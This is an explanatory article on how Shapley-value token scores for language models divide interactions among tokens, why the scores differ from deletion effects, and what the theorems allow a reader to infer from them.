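# The additivity assumption in Shapley-based explanations of language models, and what happens when tokens interact

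## Token scores from the Shapley value, and three things called additivity

A large language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A Shapley-based explanation gives each token of one particular input a number, its token score, and the scores add up to the model's output. The method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide what its members earn together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for that division, the Shapley value, and machine learning researchers later applied it to a model's inputs.

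If each token adds the same amount to the output whatever other tokens are present, a token's score is its effect. A word with the score −2 then lowers the output by 2, and the output would be 2 higher without it. Readers tend to interpret all scores this way, but a word's effect often depends on the words around it. For example, "good" makes a review sound better on its own and worse after "not". The term "additivity" adds to the confusion because the literature uses it for three separate claims, only one of which is about the model.

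### From a prompt to a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a number to every subset of the players. For a prompt, the players are the tokens, and v(S) is the model's output, expressed as one number, when the model receives only the tokens in S. A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, so a ten-token prompt produces 1,024 inputs, most of them broken sentences. Before computing any score, the analyst has to decide how to represent an absent token and which number to use as the output.

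Making tokens absent is called masking. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes the absent tokens and joins up what remains. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaces each one with a neutral padding token, so the prompt keeps its length. Both methods can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, and Camburu (2020) warns in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that this may make the scores unreliable. Another option is to fill the gap with a plausible word. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes an example that swaps one place name for others. The sentence stays natural, but the score now compares the town with other towns rather than with no town. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the general form of this choice a catch-22,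 because replacements drawn without regard to the rest of the input give unnatural inputs, while replacements that fit the rest require a further model of how the parts of the input depend on one another.

For a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, the output to be explained can be the probability of one class or its log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, also called the logit). For a language model, it can be the log-probability of a chosen next token. In the example from *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?" has eight tokens, and the answer "No" has a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of 36%. The eight token scores add up to the difference between that log-probability and the one for the baseline input. For a longer answer, the analyst can keep the original answer and compute its log-probability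 under each masked prompt. Horovicz and Goldshmidt instead let the model write a new response to each masked prompt and measure how similar its vocabulary is to that of the original response, which works even when a provider withholds the probabilities.

Whether tokens interact can depend on the scale of the output. Suppose that each of two words adds 1 to the log odds (the logit) of a positive review, alone or together, starting from 0. The words don't interact on that scale. In probabilities, the same model goes from 0.50 to 0.73 with either word and to 0.88 with both, so the first word adds 0.23 and the second adds only 0.15. For such classifiers, DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the documentation of a commercial machine-learning platform, gives the sum of the scores as the logit of the prediction minus the logit of the average prediction. Adding the scores as if they were probabilities therefore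 gives the wrong total.

### The formula, its axioms and its route to language models

Imagine that the tokens arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each receives credit for the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value of token i is its average credit over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here π runs over the orders, and P is the set of tokens that come before i in π. The orders are used only for averaging, and the tokens that are present keep their places in the sentence. Many orders share the same set P, so grouping them gives an equivalent sum over subsets S without i, in which each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) has the weight |S|!(n−|S|−1)!/n!.

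Shapley derived the formula from axioms. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, lists his original three; most later texts split one of them and arrive at four. With N for the full set of tokens:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two tokens that make the same change to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
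- **Dummy:** a token that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Linearity:** the scores for the sum of two value functions equal the sum of the scores for each.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms. They restrict only the rule for dividing, so v can be any function on the subsets, however strongly the players depend on one another.

Statisticians used the rule to divide the explained variance of a regression among its predictors, as Kumar and colleagues recount, and later methods applied it to single predictions. The version now in general use is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple function g that stands in for the complicated one:

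g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee then require that g match the model on the actual input, that missing inputs score 0, and that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input's contribution stays the same or grows alongside every set of other inputs. They conclude that only the Shapley values meet these requirements. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample showing that this uniqueness result also needs the symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee had called redundant. The form of g matters more here than the missing axiom. Lundberg and Lee define the *explanation* as additive, and they require it to match the model on the full input but not on every masked version.

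Tools for language models followed, some of which depart from the Shapley formula. Enouen and colleagues adapted the method to long documents and generated answers. Their version for generated text counts only increases in an answer's probability, so efficiency no longer holds in general. Horovicz and Goldshmidt take the average similarity over the masked prompts that contain a token, subtract the average over those that lack it, and normalise the results. With all subsets included, this weights every subset equally, whereas the Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every subset *size*. Their lowest sampling setting uses only the prompts with one token missing, and its scores rank tokens exactly by deletion effect, the change in output when that token alone is removed from the input. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a different game, in which the players are tokens of a context document and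 the value is 1 if a nearest-neighbour predictor built from them predicts the generated token, and 0 otherwise.

Other methods skip the averaging. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) holds the model's response fixed and scores a prompt token by how much more probable the response is with that token in place than when any token in the vocabulary could fill its position. This score is a kind of deletion effect, with one comparison per token.

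### The "not good" game

For the two-word input "not good", a sentiment model might give the scores v(∅) = 0, v(not) = 0, v(good) = 2 and v(not good) = −2, where positive numbers mean approval. The two tokens can be added to the input in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 − 0 = 0 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| "good", then "not" | −2 − 2 = −4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
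| Average (Shapley value) | −2 | 0 |

"Not" scores −2 and "good" scores 0. These scores sum to −2, the output for the full input minus the output for the empty input, as efficiency requires.

"Good" scores 0 because it raises the output by 2 in one order and lowers it by 2 in the other, and the Shapley value averages the two changes. By the dummy axiom, a token that never changes the output scores 0, but a token that scores 0 may still change the output.

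The scores also depend on what counts as a player, a point Kumar and colleagues make with duplicated features. Suppose the tokenizer cuts "good" into "go" and "od", and neither piece affects the output without the other. There are now three players, which can arrive in six orders. "Not" changes the output only when it arrives last, by −4, which happens in a third of the orders, so its score is −4/3. Each half of "good" gets −1/3. The model's behaviour on whole words has not changed, but a third of the negative score has moved from "not" to "good".

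### Linearity, efficiency and additive models

Many writers, including Kumar and colleagues, use "additivity" to mean the linearity axiom. Under this axiom, when two games over the same players are summed, each player's score in the new game is the sum of its scores in the original two. For example, a second sentiment model for "not good" might output 0 for the empty input, −1 for "not", 1 for "good" and 0 for both, which gives scores of −1 for "not" and 1 for "good". An ensemble that sums this model with the first one outputs 0, −1, 3 and −2 for the same inputs. Averaging over the two token orders gives −3 for "not" and 1 for "good", which are the sums of the separate scores, even though the tokens interact in the first model. The axiom doesn't restrict how tokens combine within a single game.

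Other texts use "additivity" to mean efficiency. Camburu writes "feature-additivity" for the requirement that the scores sum to the prediction minus the prediction on a baseline input, and DataRobot offers code for "verifying additivity" that checks this sum. The check succeeds for any game because the changes in each order of arrival run from v(∅) to v(N), so they sum to v(N) − v(∅), and averaging over orders doesn't change that sum. A correct total therefore shows that the software has divided the output without losing any of it, but gives no evidence that the tokens acted independently. *Feature Importance* (2023) objects to the requirement itself, on the grounds that the first axiom it lists, which is separate from linearity, "requires additivity", while one might expect importance not to add up when there are interactions.

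The claim about the model is stronger. A model is additive on a prompt if there are fixed numbers wᵢ, one per token, such that for *every* subset S

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ wᵢ, summed over the tokens i in S.

Efficiency requires one equation to hold, for the full input, while the additive model requires one for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. When all of these hold, adding token i changes the output by wᵢ regardless of the order, so its Shapley value is wᵢ. Removing the token from the full prompt then changes the output by −wᵢ, so the deletion effect is the score with its sign reversed. The "not good" game is not additive. The outputs for the single words would require weights of 0 and 2, which predict 2 for the full input, but the model's output there is −2.

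Reading these scores as deletion effects therefore gives wrong predictions. Removing "good", which has a score of 0, raises the output from −2 to 0, where a reader would expect no change. Removing "not", which has a score of −2, raises the output by 4, from −2 to 2, where a reader would expect a rise of 2. With two tokens, a token's score is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other token, so the score matches the deletion effect only if those two amounts are equal. In a longer prompt, interactions can cancel, so the score and the deletion effect may match by chance. They match for the prompt and every shortened version of it only if the model is additive on that prompt.

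The scores can also overstate the effects of deletion. Camburu sets up a toy model with known rules: it outputs 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7, and the scores are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". But removing "good" changes nothing, and removing "nice" lowers the output by only 0.1, because the remaining word is enough to produce all or most of the output. The ranking can also mislead someone choosing which word to delete to lower the output. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", with an output of 0.9, "nice" scores 0.367 and "very" scores 0.116, but removing "nice" leaves the output at 0.9, while removing "very" lowers it to 0.7.

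### Whether the Shapley value assumes additivity

Authors disagree about how to describe this. Horovicz and Goldshmidt list an "Assumption of Additivity" among the limitations of their tool. They say Shapley theory assumes that the contributions of single tokens combine by addition, which may be inaccurate where interactions dominate. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) makes the same criticism of feature importance in general and supports it with an argument from regression.

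The argument in *Beyond Additivity* starts from Lundberg and Lee's result that the Shapley values are the coefficients of an additive function fitted to the values v(S) of all the subsets by weighted least squares. The fit must be exact for the empty and the full input, and each subset of size s in between has weight (n−1)/(C(n,s)·s·(n−s)), where C(n,s) is the number of subsets of that size. The paper treats this regression as a statistical model in which every player has a true contribution, v(S) is the sum of the true contributions of the players in S plus random noise, and the Shapley values are estimates of the true contributions. If the game is not additive, the statistical model is wrong and the estimates are distorted.

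On the other account, the Shapley value summarises a game and assumes nothing about it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". This expectation is defined whether or not the player's marginal worth varies between coalitions. Lundberg and Lee note that the order of arrival matters when the model is non-linear, and they average over the orders to get their values. They mention "model linearity" as an optional assumption that makes it easier to estimate the output when some inputs are missing.

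A shared taxi illustrates the difference between the two accounts. Two passengers travel along the same road. Alone, one would pay 10 and the other 6, and together they pay 10. Under the Shapley value, they pay 7 and 3. They split the cost of the stretch they share, and the passenger who goes further pays for the rest. This is hard to fault as a way to divide the fare. She uses a payoff of this kind, where the largest contribution determines the total, as an example that violates the framework, because the formula does not recover the individual contributions of 10 and 6. The arithmetic is correct in both accounts, but they differ over whether the numbers are supposed to divide a total or to recover a fixed contribution that each player brings to every coalition.

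The Shapley value's definition is better described as summarising a game with an additive function than as assuming that the game is additive. The formula, the axioms and the uniqueness proof hold for any game, and the regression has a best fit without a noise model. In the "not good" game, the fitted function gives −2 for "not" alone and 0 for "good" alone, while the true outputs are 0 and 2. It misses both by 2, and these errors measure how much the summary leaves out. "Assumes" becomes accurate when a reader uses a token's score to predict what the model would do without that token. This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in Horovicz and Goldshmidt, who credit their method with capturing the interdependence of tokens but list additivity as a limitation. Each score averages changes in output that depend on the other tokens, but a reader can't tell from the average how they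 depend on those tokens.

*Beyond Additivity* proposes learning a strictly increasing transformation of the output that makes the game additive. This works perfectly for some games. For example, the two words that interacted only in probabilities stop interacting once the output is in log odds. But it cannot work for "not good". Since "not" alone changes nothing, an additive game must give "good" and "not good" the same value, and no strictly increasing transformation can map their current values, 2 and −2, to the same number.

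## How the Shapley value divides an interaction

One way to compute a Shapley value is to average over orders of arrival. Another is to break the output into one part for each group of tokens, then share each part equally among the tokens in that group. Both methods give the same values, but the second makes it easier to see how the Shapley value divides interactions among tokens.

### Dividends

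The part that belongs to one group is its dividend, or Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. A single token's dividend is the amount it adds to the empty input. For a pair, the dividend is what the two tokens add together, minus what each adds alone. In general, the dividend of a group T is what remains of the group's effect after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

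m(T) = v(T) − v(∅) − Σ m(L), summed over the non-empty subsets L of T other than T itself

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, use this recursive definition and describe each dividend as an AND relationship, because it counts only when every member of the group is present. In their illustration, a face detector responds to an eye, a nose and a mouth appearing together, and masking any one of the three removes the effect of the combination. Working through the recursion gives a direct formula, the Möbius transform:

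m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) · v(L), summed over all subsets L of T

For two tokens a and b, the interaction is therefore v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅).

Adding the dividends of all the groups inside S to v(∅) gives back v(S). A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ − 1 dividends, and together with v(∅) they contain the same information as the 2ⁿ outputs. In an additive model, only single tokens can have non-zero dividends.

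In the "not good" game, the dividends are 0 for "not", 2 for "good" and −2 − 0 − 2 = −4 for the pair. The interaction is larger in magnitude than either word's individual effect.

A dividend doesn't have to correspond to a mechanism inside the model, since any function on the subsets has dividends. The shared taxi, where the fare is the larger of 10 and 6, has dividends of 10 and 6 for the individual riders and −6 for the pair. The −6 subtracts the cost of the shared stretch, which both separate fares include, and doesn't reflect anything in the taxi that computes an AND.

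### The equal split

Suppose again that the tokens arrive in random order. The dividend of a group T enters the output when the last member of T arrives, and that token receives all of it. Each member is equally likely to be the last, so token i receives m(T) in a fraction 1/|T| of the orders. Adding up over all the groups that contain i gives

φᵢ = Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over the groups T that contain i

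This argument starts from an identity that *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) also uses. When token i joins a set P, the output changes by the sum of the dividends of all groups made up of i and zero or more tokens from P. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives an algebraic proof in the opposite direction, starting from the shares m(T)/|T|. It replaces each dividend with its alternating sum of outputs and collects the terms that contain the same difference v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L). The coefficient of each difference is |L|!(n−|L|−1)!/n!, the weight in Shapley's formula.

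The Shapley axioms divide an interaction equally among the tokens involved. Take a game whose output is c when all the tokens in T are present and 0 otherwise. Tokens outside T never change the output, so they get 0 by the dummy axiom. The tokens in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores sum to c. Each therefore gets c/|T|. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that every game is a weighted sum of such games, with the dividends as the weights. By linearity, a token's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all the groups it belongs to.

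The Shapley value gives each word in "not good" half of the −4 interaction, so "not" scores 0 − 2 = −2 and "good" scores 2 − 2 = 0. When the tokenizer splits "good" into two tokens, three tokens share the −4 equally, so "not" scores −4/3.

The formula also explains how a score comes apart from a deletion effect. Removing token i from the full prompt breaks up every group that contains it, so the output loses those dividends in full:

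v(N) − v(N without i) = Σ m(T), summed over the groups T that contain i

A token's Shapley value includes a share 1/|T| of the dividend of each set T that contains the token. In Camburu's toy review model, the input "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" has a dividend of 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good", 0.3 for the pair "very" and "good", −0.6 for "nice" and "good", and −0.1 for all three words. The Shapley value of "nice" is therefore 0.7 − 0.6/2 − 0.1/3 = 0.367. Deleting "nice" removes each of its dividends in full, so the deletion effect is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0. The two results differ because the Shapley value includes all of the word's individual dividend but only part of the negative dividends that reflect its redundancy with the other words.

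*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) presents the equal split as proof that the Shapley value is a fair assignment. The argument is good for a single dividend, because every member is equally necessary and the outputs give no reason to favour one of them. A linguist might object that "not" modifies "good", and so assign "good" its 2 and "not" the whole −4, which is the result when "good" is added first. The Shapley value averages this order with the opposite one because the value function contains no information about grammatical roles.

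### AND, OR and parity

Two-token games are small enough to compare completely. AND outputs 1 only if both tokens are present, as with "Hong Kong" when neither word identifies the place alone. OR outputs 1 if at least one token is present, as with "superb" and "excellent" in a review that either word would make positive. Parity outputs 1 if exactly one token is present. Two negations can work like this, since either one reverses a sentence and both together restore its meaning. The table also includes an additive game for comparison.

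| Game | Output for neither, a, b, both | Dividends of a, b, the pair | Scores of a, b | Change when one token is deleted from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0, ½, ½, 1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½ | −½ |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Parity | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0 | +1 |

The first three games all give each token a score of ½. In AND each token is necessary, in OR each is redundant, and in the additive game each contributes exactly half of the output. A reader can't tell from the scores alone which game produced them.

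In parity, both tokens score 0, yet deleting either one moves the output from 0 to 1. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a contrived admissions algorithm with the same problem. It computes g + d − 2dg, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and it admits applicants whose result is above 0. A woman applying to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department gets 2 and is admitted. If both inputs average 0 and are independent, the expected output for the woman's application is 0 when neither input is known, 1 when only one is known, and 0 when both are known. These outputs match those of parity, so gender and department both score 0, although changing gender alone would reverse the decision.

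### What the scores leave out

The Shapley value reduces 2ⁿ − 1 dividends to n scores, so the 1,023 dividends of a ten-token prompt become 10 scores. With two tokens, the scores leave one number undetermined, the interaction m. Any value of m is consistent with scores s and t if the single-token dividends are s − m/2 and t − m/2. The scores of "not good" would therefore be the same in an additive model where "not" always contributes −2 and "good" always contributes 0.

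The same thing happens with models of numerical data, where an absent feature usually takes its average or a range of typical values. *Shapley Residuals* compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ on the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average 0. Both models output 3, and every feature scores 1 in both. In the second model, the pair x₂ and x₃ has a dividend of 2, and each of the two features receives half. Although x₁ and x₂ have the same score in that model, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the output, while raising x₁ by the same amount adds 1.

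Kumar and colleagues propose reporting how much the scores leave out. They picture the subsets of tokens as the corners of a cube with one dimension per token, so that each edge stands for adding one token to a set. For token i, they look for a game vᵢ that isolates its contribution. Adding i should change vᵢ by as much as it changes v, and adding any other token should leave vᵢ unchanged. If i interacts with any other token, no game can meet both conditions on every edge, so they take the one with the smallest sum of squared errors over all the edges. The total change in vᵢ from the empty to the full input is the Shapley value of i. The remaining errors on the edges form the Shapley residual.

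A token's residual is zero exactly when the token adds the same amount to every set. Opposite interactions can cancel in a token's score, but not in its residual. With two tokens, the length of each token's residual (the square root of the sum of its squared errors) is half the size of the interaction. It is 2 for "not good", ½ for AND and OR, and 1 for parity. A residual can also be defined for a group of tokens. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residuals of x₂ and x₃ are non-zero but their residual as a group is zero, so they interact only with each other.

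The paper tests the idea on a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. The tree is accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991 (1 would mean ranking every occupied office above every empty one). For one case, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the average prediction is 0.24. Fixing the light level raises it to 0.40, fixing the hour gives 0.25, and fixing both gives 0.01. The light level therefore adds 0.16 when the hour is unknown and subtracts 0.24 when the hour is known. Its score is the average of these two effects, −0.04. The large residual shows that the features interact, with an interaction of −0.40, even though the score alone makes the light level look unimportant.

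Computing residuals exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. Kumar and colleagues consider this feasible for at most 20 to 30 features, which limits it to short prompts. They also leave open whether seeing residuals would improve people's decisions, and warn that users could misread residuals just as they misread the Shapley scores.

### Whether the linearity axiom is to blame

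Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that Shapley values suit additive models but lose their meaning for other models. They begin with a linear model, β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with independent features. Each feature's Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. This matches how people already read linear models, where a larger coefficient on a suitably scaled feature means more influence.

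They then drop the linearity axiom, which allows other rules, including one that gives dummy features 0 and splits everything else equally among the remaining features. In a linear model, this rule would give every feature that matters the same score, whatever its coefficient. The linearity axiom therefore makes the scores follow the coefficients.

Kumar and colleagues' counterexample is a product of d independent features, each with an average of 0. If even one feature is unknown, the expected product is 0, so the only non-zero dividend belongs to all d features together. The Shapley value splits this dividend equally, so all features score f(x)/d even when their values differ. For example, the inputs 10, 2 and 0.1 have a product of 2, and each scores ⅔. But raising the first input by 1 increases the product to 2.2, while raising the third by 1 increases it to 22. Kumar and colleagues conclude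 that, for someone who wants to know which change to the data would move the prediction most, Shapley values are as uninformative here as the equal-split rule is for a linear model.

The example is sound, but it isn't evidence against linearity. The product game has a single dividend, and symmetry and efficiency are enough to divide it equally. The equal-split rule, which violates linearity, also gives f(x)/d. The difficulty comes from requiring one number per feature and requiring those numbers to sum to the total. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also attributes the problem to efficiency, as *Feature Importance* does.

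Part of the objection doesn't apply to tokens, because a token is either present or masked and so has no size that the score could ignore. If ten tokens form an AND with an output of 1, equal scores rank them correctly, since deleting any one of them has the same effect. But the magnitude of the scores is misleading, because each token scores only 0.1 while deleting any one of them lowers the output by 1.

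Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called the linearity axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The objection is that adding two games together may not mean much, since players in one game have no obvious reason to care how the rule would treat its sum with another.

The first of two replies is a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, which Hart describes in his survey of the field, *Advances in Value Theory* (1990). Young replaced the linearity and dummy axioms with the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's marginal contributions, the changes the player makes on joining each set. Only the Shapley value satisfies this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry, and linearity follows from them. Someone can therefore reject the idea of adding games and still arrive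 at the same formula.

The other reply is that sums of games sometimes have a meaning. Hart notes that "average" can replace "sum" in the axiom. If a coin toss decides which of two games is played, a player's value before the toss is the average of their values in the two games. Language models give a more direct example, because the log-probability of a fixed answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer so far. By linearity, a prompt token's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the individual answer tokens, as one would want. Neither reply justifies reading a score as a fixed effect, because both defend a formula that divides interactions equally.

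### The best additive fit

The regression that Lundberg and Lee linked to the Shapley value shows where the equal split is inaccurate. Its additive function must be exact for the empty and full inputs, so with two tokens it can be wrong only on the single-token inputs. For either token alone, the true output equals the fitted output minus half the interaction. The same function is the best additive fit for both AND and OR. It gives ½ for each token alone, which is too high for AND, where the true output is 0, and too low for OR, where the true output is 1.

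With more tokens, the weights matter, and they make the fit depend more on inputs that are nearly empty or nearly complete. For ten tokens, each one-token or nine-token input has a weight of 0.1, while each five-token input has a weight of about 0.0014, one-seventieth as much. There are 252 five-token inputs, against 10 one-token and 10 nine-token inputs, but together the five-token inputs have only 36% of the total weight of the one-token inputs.

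If every subset has the same weight and the fit no longer has to be exact for the empty and full subsets, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory. TokenSHAP's scores are Banzhaf values when computed from all subsets and before normalisation. In a three-token AND worth 1, each token has a Banzhaf value of ¼ and a Shapley value of ⅓. The Shapley values sum to 1, as efficiency requires, but the Banzhaf values sum to only ¾.

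A fit with small errors would mean that the model is nearly additive on the prompt. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) work out how Shapley values relate to additivity for whole models. A generalized additive model is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … . Each function can have any shape, so the model may be far from linear, but the features don't interact. Higher-order versions also include functions of two or more features. If functions of all the features at once are allowed, any model can be written in this form, usually in many ways.

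Bordt and von Luxburg prove that choosing a value function also chooses one of these decompositions, provided that v(S) depends only on the features in S and that v(N) is the model's prediction. Each group of features has a component, which is the group's dividend as a function of the input. A feature's Shapley value is its own component plus an equal share of the component of every larger group that includes it. If the model has no interactions and masking replaces absent features without regard to those present, only the feature's own component remains. The Shapley value then recovers that component exactly, even if the features are correlated in the data. If masking instead draws values that fit the features present, the Shapley value recovers that component only if the features are independent.

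They checked this by training a generalized additive model on US census data and computing its scores with KernelSHAP, the usual approximation method. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has interactions, the scores were scattered around a curve, because two people of the same age could have different scores for age depending on their other features.

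A checkerboard function of k features is the other extreme. Its output is 0 or 1 depending on the colour of the square that the input falls in, and with evenly spread data it consists of a single k-way interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg used it to test how well one can estimate interactions from samples. They recovered a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but couldn't measure it precisely, even with a million samples for the value function. Small samples also produced spurious lower-order interactions.

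In a comparison of four kinds of classifier on four datasets, more interaction did not always go with better predictions. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the model with none. Its predictions are also easy to explain by listing the nearby examples that decided them, so large interactions are a problem for additive scores but not necessarily for every explanation of a model.

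### Interactions depend on the output scale

Tokens whose effects add in log odds can still interact in probability, and the dividend measures that interaction. If a classifier starts at log odds of 0 and each of two tokens adds 2, the pair's dividend in probability is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50, or about −0.28. Each token's Shapley value is then 0.24, but deleting one and keeping the other lowers the probability by only 0.10.

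The rest of the prompt also matters because it determines where on the probability curve the two tokens act. In the table, each token still adds exactly 2 to the log odds.

| Log odds without the two tokens | Probability with neither, one, both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |

The same two words look redundant in a review that was undecided without them, but seem to reinforce each other in one that was clearly negative. The effect remains with log-probabilities, a common choice for language models, which give an interaction of about −0.46 in the first row.

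Converting the probability to a yes-or-no decision distorts the apparent interaction further. In the first row, the model is additive in log odds, but a classifier that accepts everything above a probability of 0.6 makes the two tokens act as an OR, because either one is enough. With a threshold of 0.9, they act as an AND, because both are needed.

Kumar and Chandran (2021) compared these three outputs (log odds, probability and decision) in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, using models with two independent, normally distributed features. They found that the choice of output can change which feature matters most and whether a feature counts for or against the outcome. In one case, both features are at their average and the model leans towards "yes". Both features score 0 in log odds but have positive scores in probability. Learning that a feature has its average value leaves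 the expected log odds unchanged but reduces the uncertainty about them. Because the probability curve flattens towards 1, this raises the expected probability. Kumar and Chandran conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

The choice of baseline also changes the dividends. In a model that multiplies two inputs, 3 and 4, the interaction is 12 if an absent input counts as 0, because neither input has any effect alone. If an absent input counts as 1, the inputs have dividends of 2 and 3 and the interaction falls to 6. Changing the token that replaces a masked word can likewise shift a language model's dividends. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues from many such cases that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for studies to report alongside their scores.

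The right scale depends on the question. Log odds may describe a classifier more simply, but someone who acts on probabilities needs to know how the probability changes. Some interactions, such as "not good" and the games AND, OR and parity, stay non-additive under every strictly increasing transformation of the output, because a token that raises the output in one context lowers it or leaves it unchanged in another.

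## What theorems say can be inferred from the scores

People usually look at token scores to infer things such as what the model would output without a token, or whether a token raises or lowers the output. Several papers prove which of these conclusions follow from the scores. An example with two tokens is enough to show why it is difficult to infer the effect of deleting a token from the scores.

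### From a score to a deletion effect

Set v(∅) = 0. The score of token 1 is then

φ₁ = ½·v(1) + ½·[v(12) − v(2)]

The bracket is the amount the output falls when token 1 is removed from the full prompt, which is −D₁, where D₁ is the token's deletion effect. Rearranging gives D₁ = v(1) − 2φ₁. The score φ₁ doesn't determine v(1), the output for token 1 on its own, so any score is compatible with any deletion effect. Even both scores together don't determine the deletion effect, because they leave the interaction undetermined. All four games in this table have the scores of the "not good" game, −2 for "not" and 0 for "good".

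| Output for "not" | Output for "good" | Output for "not good" | Change on deleting "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | +4 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −7 | −5 | −2 | −3 |

With two tokens, deleting the one with the higher score always leaves the lower output, because v(1) − v(2) = φ₁ − φ₂. This does not always hold with three tokens. In Camburu's review, "nice" has a higher score than "very", but only deleting "very" lowers the output.

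In a prompt of n tokens, a token arrives last in 1/n of the orders, so the effect of deleting it from the full prompt has a weight of only 1/n in its score. If the output is a probability that is 0 for the empty input, no arrival can add more than 1, so a score above 1 − 1/n proves that deleting the token lowers the output. This threshold is ½ for two tokens and 0.9 for ten. In two-token AND and OR, every token scores exactly ½, but deleting one changes the output by −1 in AND and by 0 in OR, the two extremes that this score allows.

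A Shapley score averages a token's effect on the output over many contexts, so a token with a score of 0.3 must raise the output by at least 0.3 in some context, though perhaps not in the full prompt.

### Small changes to a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for features that vary continuously, such as income or the brightness of a pixel. The paper examines what a feature's attribution score reveals about the effect of small changes to that feature. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, a task known as recourse. Someone checking an X-ray classifier might want to know whether its output depends on a spurious feature, such as a watermark.

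The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. This property is also called efficiency. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. This requirement is narrower than Shapley's linearity axiom because it applies only to models without interactions. Both conditions hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

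Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule, possibly a random one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis across all models for which that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis across all models for which the alternative is true. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets ½ for both. Guessing with different odds raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so they still sum to 1. The main theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can achieve a sum above 1.

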